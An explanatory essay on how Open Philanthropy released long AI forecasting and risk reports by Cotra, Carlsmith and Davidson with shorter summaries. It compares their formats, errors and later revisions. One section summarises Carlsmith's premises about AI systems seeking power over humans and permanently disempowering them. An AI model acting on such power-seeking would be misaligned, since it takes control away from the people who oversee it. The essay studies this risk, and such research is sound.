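# Publishing long AI risk reports with short summaries: how Open Philanthropy did it and how readers responded

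## The three reports and the short versions that went with them

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, released several very long reports on AI between 2020 and 2023. Three of the best known are Ajeya Cotra's (2020), on when AI might transform the world; Joseph Carlsmith's (2021), on the chance that people lose control of it; and Tom Davidson's (2023), on how fast AI might go from doing a fifth of the world's mental work to doing all of it.

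The reports are technical and take many hours to read, and many people first encountered them in a shorter form, such as a forum post, an interview, an abridged paper or a blogger's digest. Some of these short versions are authors' summaries, by the person who wrote the full report. The rest are outside summaries, by anyone else, including the author's colleagues. Nobody ran a controlled comparison of readers with and without a good summary, so the evidence of the short versions' effects comes from the dates, the texts and the arguments that followed.

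### Open Philanthropy and its worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017. On 18 November 2025 it announced that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving, mainly because it now worked with many donors besides Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving 2025). In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving 2025), its communications director gave another reason. "Open" had stood partly for an unusual degree of transparency, but the early habit of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert had not scaled well.

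That retreat had started long before. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, argued that near-complete explanation of every decision suited GiveWell but not Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded and led. His example was two blog posts on AI, which had taken more than 70 hours of his own time, plus the time of many colleagues, and still gave only a broad outline of the case. Increasingly, the staff had reasons for their views that they could not publish with reasonable effort.

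The "Worldview Investigations" project, which started in 2019, tackled this gap where the most money depended on it. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the team would pick out debatable views that drove the choice of causes, examine the arguments for and against them, and publish something that outsiders could criticise. He had not settled on a format, but his best guess was write-ups "with strong reasoning transparency", and he also considered recorded conversations and summaries of them. He did not mention a short companion to each write-up.

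In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalled the team's early shorthand for its hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted a thoughtful person with no trust in the staff to be able to understand their picture of AI, and then either agree with it or show them where it was wrong. It took GiveWell's write-ups on bednets as its model. People who cared a great deal could study such a document in depth and others could "spot-check" it, though the team knew that most of its potential audience would do neither.

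The reports gave their authors' own views. In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that the organization had no institutional view on AI and that they often disagreed with one another. Carlsmith called his 2021 draft personal, rough and unstable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk theorist, did not fully accept these disclaimers. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the funder's view.

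### Reasoning transparency

Muehlhauser (2017), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained what the phrase in Karnofsky's plan means in a guide for analysts dated 1 December of that year. To decide how far to change their minds, readers of an analysis need to know how confident the author is, on what grounds, and what shortcuts the author took. Scientists meet part of this need through methods sections and open data, but they seldom say how sure they are of each claim, and they sometimes cite a whole book without a page number.

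Muehlhauser's example of the full standard was GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Each point in the review's summary links to a longer section with the evidence. Most of the 125 endnotes contain the support for a claim, such as a quotation from a study or a link to a spreadsheet. The review also has a table of sources with archived copies, a list of open questions, and a link to a separate review of the evidence on bednets, built the same way. Muehlhauser called this a relatively "extreme" model, probably more work than it is worth for most analysts, and he included his own employer among those who should not attempt it. GiveWell has a reason to do the extra work, since it advises strangers on where to give and offers its openness as grounds for trusting that advice.

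The rest of the guide is about getting much of the benefit with little effort. Muehlhauser's first recommendation is to open with a summary of key takeaways, each linked to the later section that argues for it. If the summary has no such links, a linked table of contents directly below it will do. Readers then get the conclusions quickly and can go straight to the argument for any they doubt. Without the links, they must take the conclusions on trust or search the whole document for the argument, so the links make Carlsmith's spot-check practical.

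Muehlhauser also asked authors to show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. He faulted his earlier report on carbohydrates and obesity because readers could not tell that randomised trials had influenced him most. He thought a word like "likely" was enough for side issues, but for a central claim he preferred a probability where it was worth the effort, partly because readers understand words like "plausible" differently. Some of his techniques take almost no effort, such as writing "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim taken from someone else's review.

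### What the reports are about

Transformative AI is, in Karnofsky's words, AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". The usual comparison is with the Industrial Revolution, but each author's exact definition differs. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

Cotra, who now works on the technical staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked when transformative AI would arrive. Her report, "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors", is usually called Bio Anchors. It estimates when training such a system would become affordable, and Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the plainest account of the method. It starts with an estimate of how much computing the human brain does and assumes that a transformative system needs a model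 about ten times that size. Training works by trial and error, so a task that takes months costs far more to train than one that takes a second of thought. For the longest tasks, Karnofsky put the cost at around a million trillion dollars in 2021 prices, far more than the world's wealth. Cotra then projected better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets, and looked for the year in which someone could afford the training. Since nobody knew which biological comparison was right, she spread her probabilities over several, including one based on the computation done by all animals over the whole of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she reserved 10% of her probability in case every comparison was far too low. Her median forecast in 2020 was roughly 2050, which is now of historical interest. According to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022),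 she wrote the report between May 2019 and July 2020. It has four parts and runs to more than 200 pages with appendices, and she released it as a draft in a Google Drive folder with a model written in Python.

Carlsmith's report covered existential risk from power-seeking AI, the possibility that AI systems pursue power over humans in ways nobody intended and that humanity permanently loses control of its future. It broke an existing argument into six premises, which hold that by 2070 (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build agents that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power with high-impact results; (5) this grows until humans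 are disempowered; and (6) the disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held, and multiplied them. In 2021, his estimate was about 5%. The report came out as a draft in a public Google document, and Carlsmith described a later abridgement as less than half as long. He joined the AI company Anthropic in November 2025 and has worked there on the constitution for its model Claude.

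Davidson, now a senior research fellow at Forethought, built on Cotra's framework but asked about pace. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defined takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they gave it priority. (In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takeoff is a later stretch, from human-level AI to superintelligence.) Davidson treated the problem as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from the 20% system to one that can perform every task, where effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.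 For the largest training run this gives:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The speed is therefore the sum of the three factors' growth rates. Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and the crossing takes eight years. In the full version, AI speeds up research as it automates more of the work, and the best guess falls to five years. In 2023, Davidson ran the model many times with varied inputs, and the median forecast was about three years. The report has four parts and a folder of further material, and Davidson advised against reading it from top to bottom.

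### When the short versions appeared

Cotra announced her draft on 18 September 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she linked to the folder and asked for feedback, but gave no median year, probabilities or chart. She explained that the numbers were still in flux and that she had not fully worked in the comments received since July. She preferred that people not share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting only the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors.

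That was reasonable for a draft, but readers who wanted only the gist had to choose between the folder and someone else's digest. Digests soon appeared. The *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised AI safety research, featured the report in the title of its 14 October issue. Cotra explained the work herself the following May in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), which came out only as a transcript because of a recording fault. Karnofsky's summary for lay readers appeared more than eleven months after the draft. Scott Alexander, the best-known blogger to discuss the report, wrote about it in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

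| Full report | Date | Short version | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 18 September 2020 | LessWrong announcement, no results | Author |
| Cotra | 14 October 2020 | *Alignment Newsletter* digest | Outsider |
| Cotra | 28 May 2021 | AXRP interview, transcript only | Author, in conversation |
| Cotra | 31 August 2021 | Lay summary by Karnofsky | Colleague |
| Cotra | 2022 | Blog essay, *Biological Anchors* | Outsider |
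| Cotra | 6 June 2022 | Visual summary by Epoch AI | Outsider |
| Cotra | 2 August 2022 | Update by Cotra, restating the 2020 estimates | Author |
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Forum announcement, two paragraphs, no results | Author |
| Carlsmith | March 2023 | Abridged paper by Carlsmith | Author |
| Carlsmith | 28 October 2023 | Summary on the Effective Altruism Forum | Outsider |
| Davidson | 23 January 2023 | Forum post of takeaways, with interactive model | Author |
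| Davidson | 27 June 2023 | Web edition by Davidson, with abstract and two summaries | Author |

Open Philanthropy did not always wait to summarise its reports. On 8 September 2020, ten days before Cotra's announcement, it published a blog post summarising the key points of another report from the same project, Carlsmith's study of the brain's computing power. Davidson's earlier report on AI timelines also got a blog post, in March 2021. Cotra's Bio Anchors and Carlsmith's risk report more likely got late summaries because they went out as drafts for comment, and a polished summary of a draft can seem premature. Yet Epoch AI still described Bio Anchors as a draft in June 2022, when it had been in public use for 21 months.

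Carlsmith's announcement in April 2021 was sparser than Cotra's. In two paragraphs, he linked to the document, invited feedback and said the views were his own. He later added links to a video talk, an audio recording and a preprint, so readers had easier ways to learn about the report before the abridged paper came out. That paper took almost two years. Carlsmith prepared it for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. When he announced it, he also offered an "even shorter version" consisting of three paragraphs from the conclusion, the last of which included his estimate of the risk.

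In his January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson warned that he was not summarising the report, but he gave his probabilities and the takeaways he thought would hold even for people who rejected the framework. Readers could also enter their own assumptions in an interactive model that Epoch AI had built. The June web edition is the only one of the three full reports built around the author's own summaries. It opens with an abstract, a short summary and a long summary, which the January draft may also have had. The short summary lists the framework's main assumptions and limitations, and several of them have a link marked "More" to the longer discussion, much as Muehlhauser had recommended in 2017.

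## Dividing a report into versions for different readers

An author can divide a long report into versions in five steps: decide who will read each one, choose what each must contain, link each claim to its support, test the versions on readers, and release them together. Davidson took most of these steps with his takeoff report, so his versions, including their mistakes, are the best ones to study.

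### Who will read what

On Open Philanthropy's page for the report, Davidson recommended different materials for three kinds of reader. Those without a technical background should watch a video talk, read a blog post, and then try the interactive model. Moderately technical readers should read the short summary, try the interactive model, and then read the long summary. People who know growth economics, or who are "particularly mathsy", might prefer a concise mathematical description of the model.

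Davidson suggested using sections of the full report as longer discussions of particular assumptions, and none of the reading routes covers the report from start to finish. For people who wanted more after the long summary, he listed six parts in order of how worthwhile he thought they were. He put the evidence on the distance between the 20% system and the 100% system first because he considered that distance one of the most important and uncertain inputs.

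Davidson structured the full report to fit this plan. The two summaries are its sections 0 and 1, so the first part of the main document, *Takeoff speeds report*, begins at section 2 and opens with an instruction to read both summaries first. He recommended skipping section 2 unless the reader was curious about measures of takeoff he had decided not to focus on. Readers who skip it miss a table of how long world output took to double, going back to 5000 BC.

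Readers can be sorted by more than technical background. A funder who commissions a report in order to act on it may know little mathematics and still need the most thorough version, with notes on the support for nearly every claim, probabilities for dozens of claims, and reviews by outside experts who disagree with one another. Most of this can go in appendices and endnotes, which make up 83% of the words in Muehlhauser's report on animal consciousness.

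### What each version of Davidson's report adds

In the two-paragraph abstract, Davidson posed his question and gave his best guess of the gap in effective compute, 10,000-fold, and the model's median prediction of "just 3 years". He gave no range and did not say whether he believed the model. The three-year prediction also does not quite match that gap. He wrote that he had simulated how long effective compute would take to grow "by this amount", but with a 10,000-fold gap and his best guesses for everything else, the model gives five years. The three-year median comes from a large set of simulations in which the median gap was only about 2,000-fold.

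The short summary adds definitions, the formula for effective compute, a plausible range for the gap (from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold) and a list of limitations. Its most useful addition is a pair of tables, one showing the output of 10,000 runs of the model, each with randomly drawn inputs, and the other showing Davidson's own beliefs. The figures below are his 2023 forecasts, in years, for the time from 20% to 100%. In the first row, for example, the model gives a 10% chance that takeoff across the whole economy lasts less than 0.8 years.

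| Percentile | Whole economy: model | Whole economy: Davidson | AI research: model | AI research: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

Davidson's own estimates were considerably more uncertain than his model's, but the medians for the whole economy are almost the same, so the headline estimate alone doesn't show the difference. He put about ten percentage points more on a takeoff of under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model cannot represent. He also expected takeoff to be about 30% longer in general, because of the time it takes to gather data, put AI to use and move people into other work. He made these adjustments by eye and called his probabilities "massively in flux". Because the simulation's results and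 his judgement are in separate tables, a reader can accept one and reject the other.

In the long summary, Davidson showed how his estimate of takeoff went from eight years in his simple "toy" model to three. The full model adds bottlenecks that the toy model left out, which raises the estimate to 12 years. Automation by AI then lowers it to five. The simulations exclude combinations in which AI that can do everything is fairly easy to train but the gap is very large. These are impossible because the gap has to fit between today's largest training run and the one needed for that system. Excluding them lowers the median gap and cuts takeoff to four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy cuts it to three.

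The small table at the end of this passage includes only three of the five figures: 8, 5 and 3. They are easier to remember than all five, but they make it look as though every refinement shortened takeoff, when the first one lengthened it by half.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the model's website, which has a playground for entering inputs, four sets of results and the mathematical description. The playground also gives Davidson's reasons for his preferred inputs. The most important input is the compute needed to train a system that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he knew that some people thought this far too high. When he reran the simulations with a median of about 10^31, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

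### Why the forum post is not a summary

Davidson wrote his January 2023 forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, also for people who think his model is wrong and so have little use for a summary of it. He concluded there that takeoff could last less than a year even if AI improves smoothly. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human cognitive work, then tripling the size of a model might be enough to take AI from under 20% of that work to all of it, at a time when AI was already improving fast. Davidson also gave the case for a long takeoff. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it might automate a fifth of the work by methods that don't help with the rest. People may already have automated more than 80% of the mental work of 1700, when most people farmed, and they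 are still far from building machines that can do everything. In 2023, he estimated a probability of about 40% that takeoff would last more than five years.

Readers can weigh these arguments without running simulations, but the probabilities are harder to separate from the model. Davidson argued that takeoff would last more than ten years only if full automation were very hard to achieve, partly because he had tried to get a longer takeoff out of the model and found it difficult. People who reject the framework therefore have less reason to accept the percentages, though they can still accept the arguments.

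The post also includes material that would be secondary in a faithful summary, such as the difference between what AI could do and what organisations let it do. Davidson guessed that AI might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years, but that putting it to work in more than 95% of them would take about ten, if the AI did what people intended. He also gave his forecast in a form easier to take in than a percentile table, with roughly a 10% chance of a takeoff in under three months, 25% in under a year, 50% in under three years and 80% in under ten.

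### Carlsmith's abridged argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) called for a different treatment. Its conclusion depends on six successive premises. The abstract lists all six along with the estimate, and the introduction gives them again in full. This tells readers what Carlsmith thought, but someone who doubts the third premise, for example, needs to see the argument for it. A table of results can't supply that argument, and readers have no inputs to adjust beyond the six probabilities.

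Carlsmith's 2023 *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* links to an abridged paper in which he cut the argument by more than half. Readers can follow the case from start to finish without opening the original. This is nearly essential in a printed collection, where readers can't click through to a longer discussion.

Carlsmith also presented the argument in a talk to Harvard Effective Altruism, a student group, in March 2022. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* includes the talk, the slides and a lightly edited transcript. Both the full report and the shorter version have audio recordings, and the first recording of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* follows the report section by section.

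These formats differ mainly in how long they take and whether they require reading, while Davidson's versions differ in what they contain. Carlsmith's approach suits a single line of argument, where the conclusion doesn't follow if a step is left out. But even the abridged paper is long, and a reader who wants detail on one premise and a sentence on each of the others has to put that version together themselves.

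### Linking a claim to its support

In 2017, Muehlhauser advised linking each point in a summary to its evidence. The 10,000-fold gap in the abstract shows how this can work. In the long summary, Davidson gave a table of the evidence for that number, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The way AI abilities had improved with training compute suggested a gap of about five, and comparisons of brain size, among humans and between species, suggested about two. The gap would be more than five if the hardest tasks need training on problems that take months to think through. The difficulty of automating only part of a job pointed to a smaller gap. Davidson settled on four and linked to the full section. A reader can get from the abstract to the evidence in two steps and see along the way that different kinds of evidence suggest different gaps.

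Linking to evidence doesn't show that it is relevant. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a published review of Davidson's report, the reviewer objected that Davidson had treated several of these items as estimates to average when they were lower bounds. The reviewer also doubted that AI's progress within one game, such as Go, was relevant to the gap between different kinds of work, and asked him to explain how each piece of evidence related to the question. One sentence of explanation beside each link would have partly met this request.

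### Testing the versions on readers

The same review is the best available account of how Davidson's versions worked for a reader. The reviewer was first asked which sections they had read and whether they could briefly summarise the central approach, which are good questions for any such test. The reviewer read the report much as Davidson recommended, closely reading the abstract, both summaries, two sections of the full report and the mathematical description, using the playground, and skimming everything else.

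The reviewer, who followed machine learning research "very closely", was "fairly confused" until reaching the long summary and the playground. The reviewer wanted the abstract and short summary to give more detail, especially on definitions and how the model worked. Other requests were to present the model as the main product, link to the playground early, and point out each change in the definition of takeoff. "Don't expect the reader to keep track of this stuff," the reviewer wrote.

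The answers also suggest a misunderstanding that the reviewer did not mention. Davidson's gap starts from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The reviewer at one point described it as the wider gap between the easiest useful task for an AI and the hardest, and went on to argue that Davidson's estimate might be too small. Some of that disagreement may have been about the definition. Asking people to restate a report in their own words can reveal this kind of misunderstanding, but asking whether they found it clear would not.

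The review comes from one expert reader, so it isn't evidence about the video, the blog post or their intended audiences. But it seems to have been useful. The reviewer had suggested illustrating the gap with a picture by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows AI's abilities as a rising tide slowly covering a landscape of human skills, and the June 2023 edition has that picture in the long summary. The edition also has footnotes repeating the definitions, and a warning about a point the reviewer had found confusing, that a narrow gap makes takeoff faster but delays its end point. Davidson thanked more than two dozen people for feedback, so others may have asked for the same things.

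Health researchers have run the kind of controlled test that is missing here. *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development* (Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial with 70 health professionals attending a week-long workshop in Nairobi on guidelines for newborn and child care. A month in advance, each person received evidence on three topics, each in a different format: a full systematic review alone, a review with a table of findings, or a layered package of a short summary, a plain narrative report and the full review. The researchers randomly chose which topic came in which format for each person. Sixty-five participants then completed a written test with the documents in front of them.

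The layered package did not help participants answer more questions correctly. They got 62% right with it and 70% with the full review alone, a difference small enough to be chance. But they rated the layered package about half a point higher on a five-point scale of clarity and ease of access, and 53% preferred the narrative report to the full review, while 25% preferred the review. The researchers designed the trial to detect only a very large difference in correct answers, 40 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. A wider review of six studies, *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, similarly found that summaries may be easier to understand, but that it is unclear whether they lead policymakers to use more evidence.

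*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 334 American adults a 21-, 14- or 3-page consent form for the same stroke study. Readers of the 14-page form scored 79.3% on a comprehension test, against 65.7% for the 21-page form and 69.3% for the 3-page form. The 14-page form also used simpler language than the 21-page one, so length alone does not explain that difference. But the 3-page form was about as easy to read as the 14-page one, and its readers still scored ten points lower. About 96% of readers in both of these groups said they felt well informed.

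These results apply only partly to AI reports. Questions about a treatment or a consent form have correct answers, but much of what a reader should learn from an AI forecast is how unsure to be, and neither trial measured that. The trials also gave participants the documents to read, whereas people choose whether to read a forum post. The safest lesson is to test what readers understand, since in both trials their sense of clarity was a poor guide to it. Emanuel and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people routinely ignore a full consent form when it comes with a short summary. If readers of AI reports do the same, the main caveats have to be in the shortest version.

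### Releasing the versions together, and what they cost

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, is about the danger of a small group using AI to seize power. It has a one-paragraph abstract, a summary of a few pages and the full text in one document, all dated 15 April 2025. The summary has a heading for each of the three ways in which AI raises the risk, then recommendations for AI developers and governments, with a pointer to the section that has the details. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives a headline estimate, so readers can't reduce the report to a percentage.

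The newsletter version, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, saved effort by reusing the report's text, opening with the first sentence of the abstract and continuing with the summary. Reusing text also makes the report repetitive, since anyone who reads it from the top meets the three risk factors in the abstract, the summary, the introduction and again at the start of section 3. Yet a useful caveat is left until the introduction, after the summary. The introduction acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, and adds that the dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Someone who stops at the summary sees the call to start preparing "today" without the first point and has to infer the second.

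Nobody has published how many hours Davidson's versions took, but Karnofsky spent 70 hours on two blog posts, which suggests that even short pieces take a lot of time. Each version also makes later corrections more work. Both of Davidson's summaries include the two percentile tables, so a new run of the model means changing the same figures in both, and probably in the abstract and the forum post too.

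Some of his figures are inconsistent. The 90th percentile for takeoff is 12.5 years in the simulation table but about 11 in the text of the long summary. The model also assumes that investment in AI speeds up once the world "wakes up" to its economic value. On Open Philanthropy's page, this happens when AI can automate 6% of tasks according to the main text, but 3% according to a footnote. Neither inconsistency changes the conclusions much. Each is within a single page, so publishing everything on the same day would not have prevented it, but checking every version against one list of figures and definitions before release probably would have.

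Releasing the versions together does help with differences that build up over time. Davidson's versions came out over about five months. In March 2023, he presented what was still a draft at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in a talk recorded as *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2022 in the January post but in 2020 in the June edition, and a reader who compares the two cannot tell whether he changed the measure or mistyped the date.

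## Stating the main estimate and keeping it current

Small inconsistencies like Davidson's multiply when other people retell a report, most visibly in the headline estimate. Different texts put the Bio Anchors median, the year by which Cotra gave even odds of transformative AI, at 2050, 2052, 2053 or 2055. All four years come from one 2020 forecast, which is now of historical interest. They differ mostly because of rounding, but some of the report's other figures changed by mistake.

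### Four years for one median

| Text | Even odds by | Nearer-term figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model output | 2053 | 9% by 2031, 11% by 2032 |
| Cotra's report | 2050 | 18% by 2036 |
| Karnofsky's summary, 2021 | 2055 ("~50%") | more than 10% by 2036 |
| *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review | 2052 | 10% by 2031 |
| Epoch AI's summary, 2022 | 2052 (Cotra's choice: 2050) | 10% by 2031 |

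Epoch AI explains that Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The gap between 2052 and 2053 is probably due to truncation. In the model's output, the probability passes 10% between 2031 and 2032, and both Alexander and Epoch AI give the earlier year. Rounding down in the same way would turn 2053 into 2052. Karnofsky's 2055 is looser but not wrong, since anyone who gives 50% by 2050 must give at least that much by 2055, though a reader would take 2055 for the median.

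Alexander found that readers who check the spreadsheet to settle the matter also have to type Cotra's weights into a table in the bottom left corner before it reproduces her result.

The rounding mattered at least once. Yudkowsky attacked the report partly by invoking "Platt's Law", a half-serious rule that every forecaster puts strong AI thirty years away. Thirty years from 2020 is 2050, and in Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue the Open Philanthropy character admits that the report's median matches the rule exactly. Alexander used 2052, which is 32 years away. In *Biological Anchors* he compared that with a median of 25 years, which another analyst had found in past forecasts after excluding predictions later than 2100, and he wondered whether the difference was enough to clear Cotra of following the rule. Neither year supports much of an argument, because the median moved to about 2065 when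 Alexander put his own assumptions into the spreadsheet, and he thought even that was not much of a change.

Other figures changed in ways that rounding can't explain. Cotra's main comparison with the brain has three versions, depending on whether the AI has to learn from tasks lasting minutes, hours or years. Alexander reports her weights as 20%, 30% and 15%, while Epoch AI reports 15%, 30% and 20%. Somebody swapped the first and the last, and because both sets add up to 65%, checking the total wouldn't reveal the error. The estimate for all the computation done by evolution varies even more. Alexander and Epoch AI both put it at about 10^41 operations. Later in the same review, Alexander gives 10^43 while paraphrasing Yudkowsky, and four years later he gave 10^45, ten thousand times the original figure.

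### A check on Karnofsky's table

Karnofsky also wrote a post that compared nine pieces of research in one table, followed by his own forecast. In 2021 he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The next year, a team in a red-teaming challenge, an exercise in constructive criticism, checked whether the table represented its sources accurately.

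The team compared Karnofsky's figures with those in the three pieces that gave probabilities by year: a survey of AI experts, Bio Anchors and Davidson's earlier report on timelines. They reported that all the figures agreed to one significant digit. That standard is loose, because the survey's 25% by 2036 matches Karnofsky's "~20%" only if 25 rounds down, and one significant digit can't distinguish between calendar years in this century.

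They then fitted curves to the three sets of figures to see whether Karnofsky's own forecast followed from them, and concluded that it was consistent. The match is weak for 2060, when the curves gave between 11% and 42% and Karnofsky gave 50%. Some of that gap arose because the team fitted the curves only to the figures for 2036 and 2100. Their curve for Bio Anchors reaches about 40% in 2060, although Cotra already had 50% by 2050. They also asked Karnofsky to explain how he had weighed the sources, which the table could not show.

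The most useful thing they found was that Karnofsky's table gave only best guesses, though he acknowledged the uncertainty elsewhere. Cotra had named a "most aggressive plausible median" of about 2040 and a most conservative one of about 2090. She thought probabilities from 2% to 45% might be defensible for 2036, and from 60% to 90% for 2100. One more column would have shown readers that the plausible medians spanned fifty years, which makes the choice between 2050 and 2055 minor by comparison.

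The checkers made a mistake too, swapping the 2040 and 2090 medians until a commenter noticed. The commenter also warned them not to average the two. Cotra had offered the medians as views she could imagine holding, not as the ends of a formal confidence interval.

### What happened to the warning about algorithms

Bio Anchors depends on a forecast of how fast better algorithms will cut the computing required for a given result. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," Cotra wrote, adding that she had spent less time on this than on any of the model's other main components. She relied mostly on one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less computing than the 2012 model to reach the same performance, or a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time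 of two to three years, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a simple image benchmark but not at a transformative model that did not yet exist. She expected many readers to want a different figure.

Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026 and found that this input had caused the most error. He used a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who had checked the assumptions in Davidson's model against newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computing, but they had expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, and the actual rate was about threefold. Smaller errors, such as leaving out longer training runs, also made the forecast growth too slow. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If growth is constant, a gap of twelve orders of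 magnitude takes less than 12 years to close at the faster rate, rather than nearly 22. With the new numbers, Davidson's model put human-level AI in 2030.

(The figure 3.6 needs care. It appears twice in the Astral Codex Ten essay, once for the growth in effective compute that the forecasters expected and once for the observed growth in compute alone.)

Alexander was comparing an old forecast with newer ones, since the event itself had not happened, and his diagnosis is open to dispute. When Cotra shortened her own timeline in 2022, faster algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons. Her forecast was also for AI that could speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, but Alexander called this "human-level AI" in 2022 and "AGI" in 2026. At least one defender of the report has argued that 2050 is still a reasonable median for the event Cotra defined.

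Even so, the input Cotra had flagged as her least researched, the estimate of algorithmic progress, turned out to matter a great deal, and most people who learned of the report through a short version would not have known about her warning. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that all the numbers were in flux, without singling any out. Karnofsky warned that the method needed many uncertain estimates. He discussed whether it was too aggressive or too conservative, including the possibility of far more efficient training, but did not mention how little she had researched the algorithms estimate. Epoch AI mentioned that Cotra relied heavily on one study, and Alexander's 2022 review explained the study and her adjustment to it, but neither included her warning. One critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, did quote it, to show how much a complicated model could depend on a few rough guesses.

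The summarisers had a reason for looking elsewhere. Cotra had named the length of the tasks an AI must learn from as the largest source of uncertainty, and Epoch AI repeated this. Karnofsky likewise reported that technical reviewers found the treatment of task type the most contentious part. But the input an author is least sure how to set may not be the one the author has studied least, so a good summary needs to mention both.

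Readers could have tested the algorithm figure themselves, and Alexander came close in 2022, when he replaced Cotra's two to three years with roughly the original rate from Hernandez and Brown. But he also changed the weights, the spending limit, economic growth and the price trend for computing, and several of those changes pushed the date back. The date moved by 13 years in total, and he could not tell how much of that came from the algorithm figure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that Cotra had entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single value rather than a range, so the model's spread of dates left out her uncertainty about it. Davidson's separate tables for his model and his own beliefs were one way around this problem.

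### Two revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She moved it mainly because she had been picturing AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research, and now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. The first change altered what she was forecasting rather than correcting an input, as the second did, so the old and new medians are not dates for the same event.

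Cotra gave probabilities for several dates, so readers could check them against one another, which a median alone would not have allowed. She had put 10% at around 2026, which left five percentage points for the next four years and twenty for the six after that. Commenters pointed out that this dip in the yearly probability made little sense.

Within a day, Stein-Perlman (2022) shared a link to the update on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, a post with one sentence about the new median and a recommendation to read the rest. A reader, Yonatan Cale, suggested adding the word "median" and the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would conclude they were safe until 2040.

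Carlsmith revised his estimate more quietly. In May 2022 he added a parenthesis to the end of his report's abstract, right after the original figure of about 5%, saying that his estimate had since risen to above 10%. Putting both numbers and their dates in one place is good practice. But "above 10%" has no upper bound, and he didn't say there which of the six premises had become more likely, so readers can't compare the two estimates to see what changed his mind.

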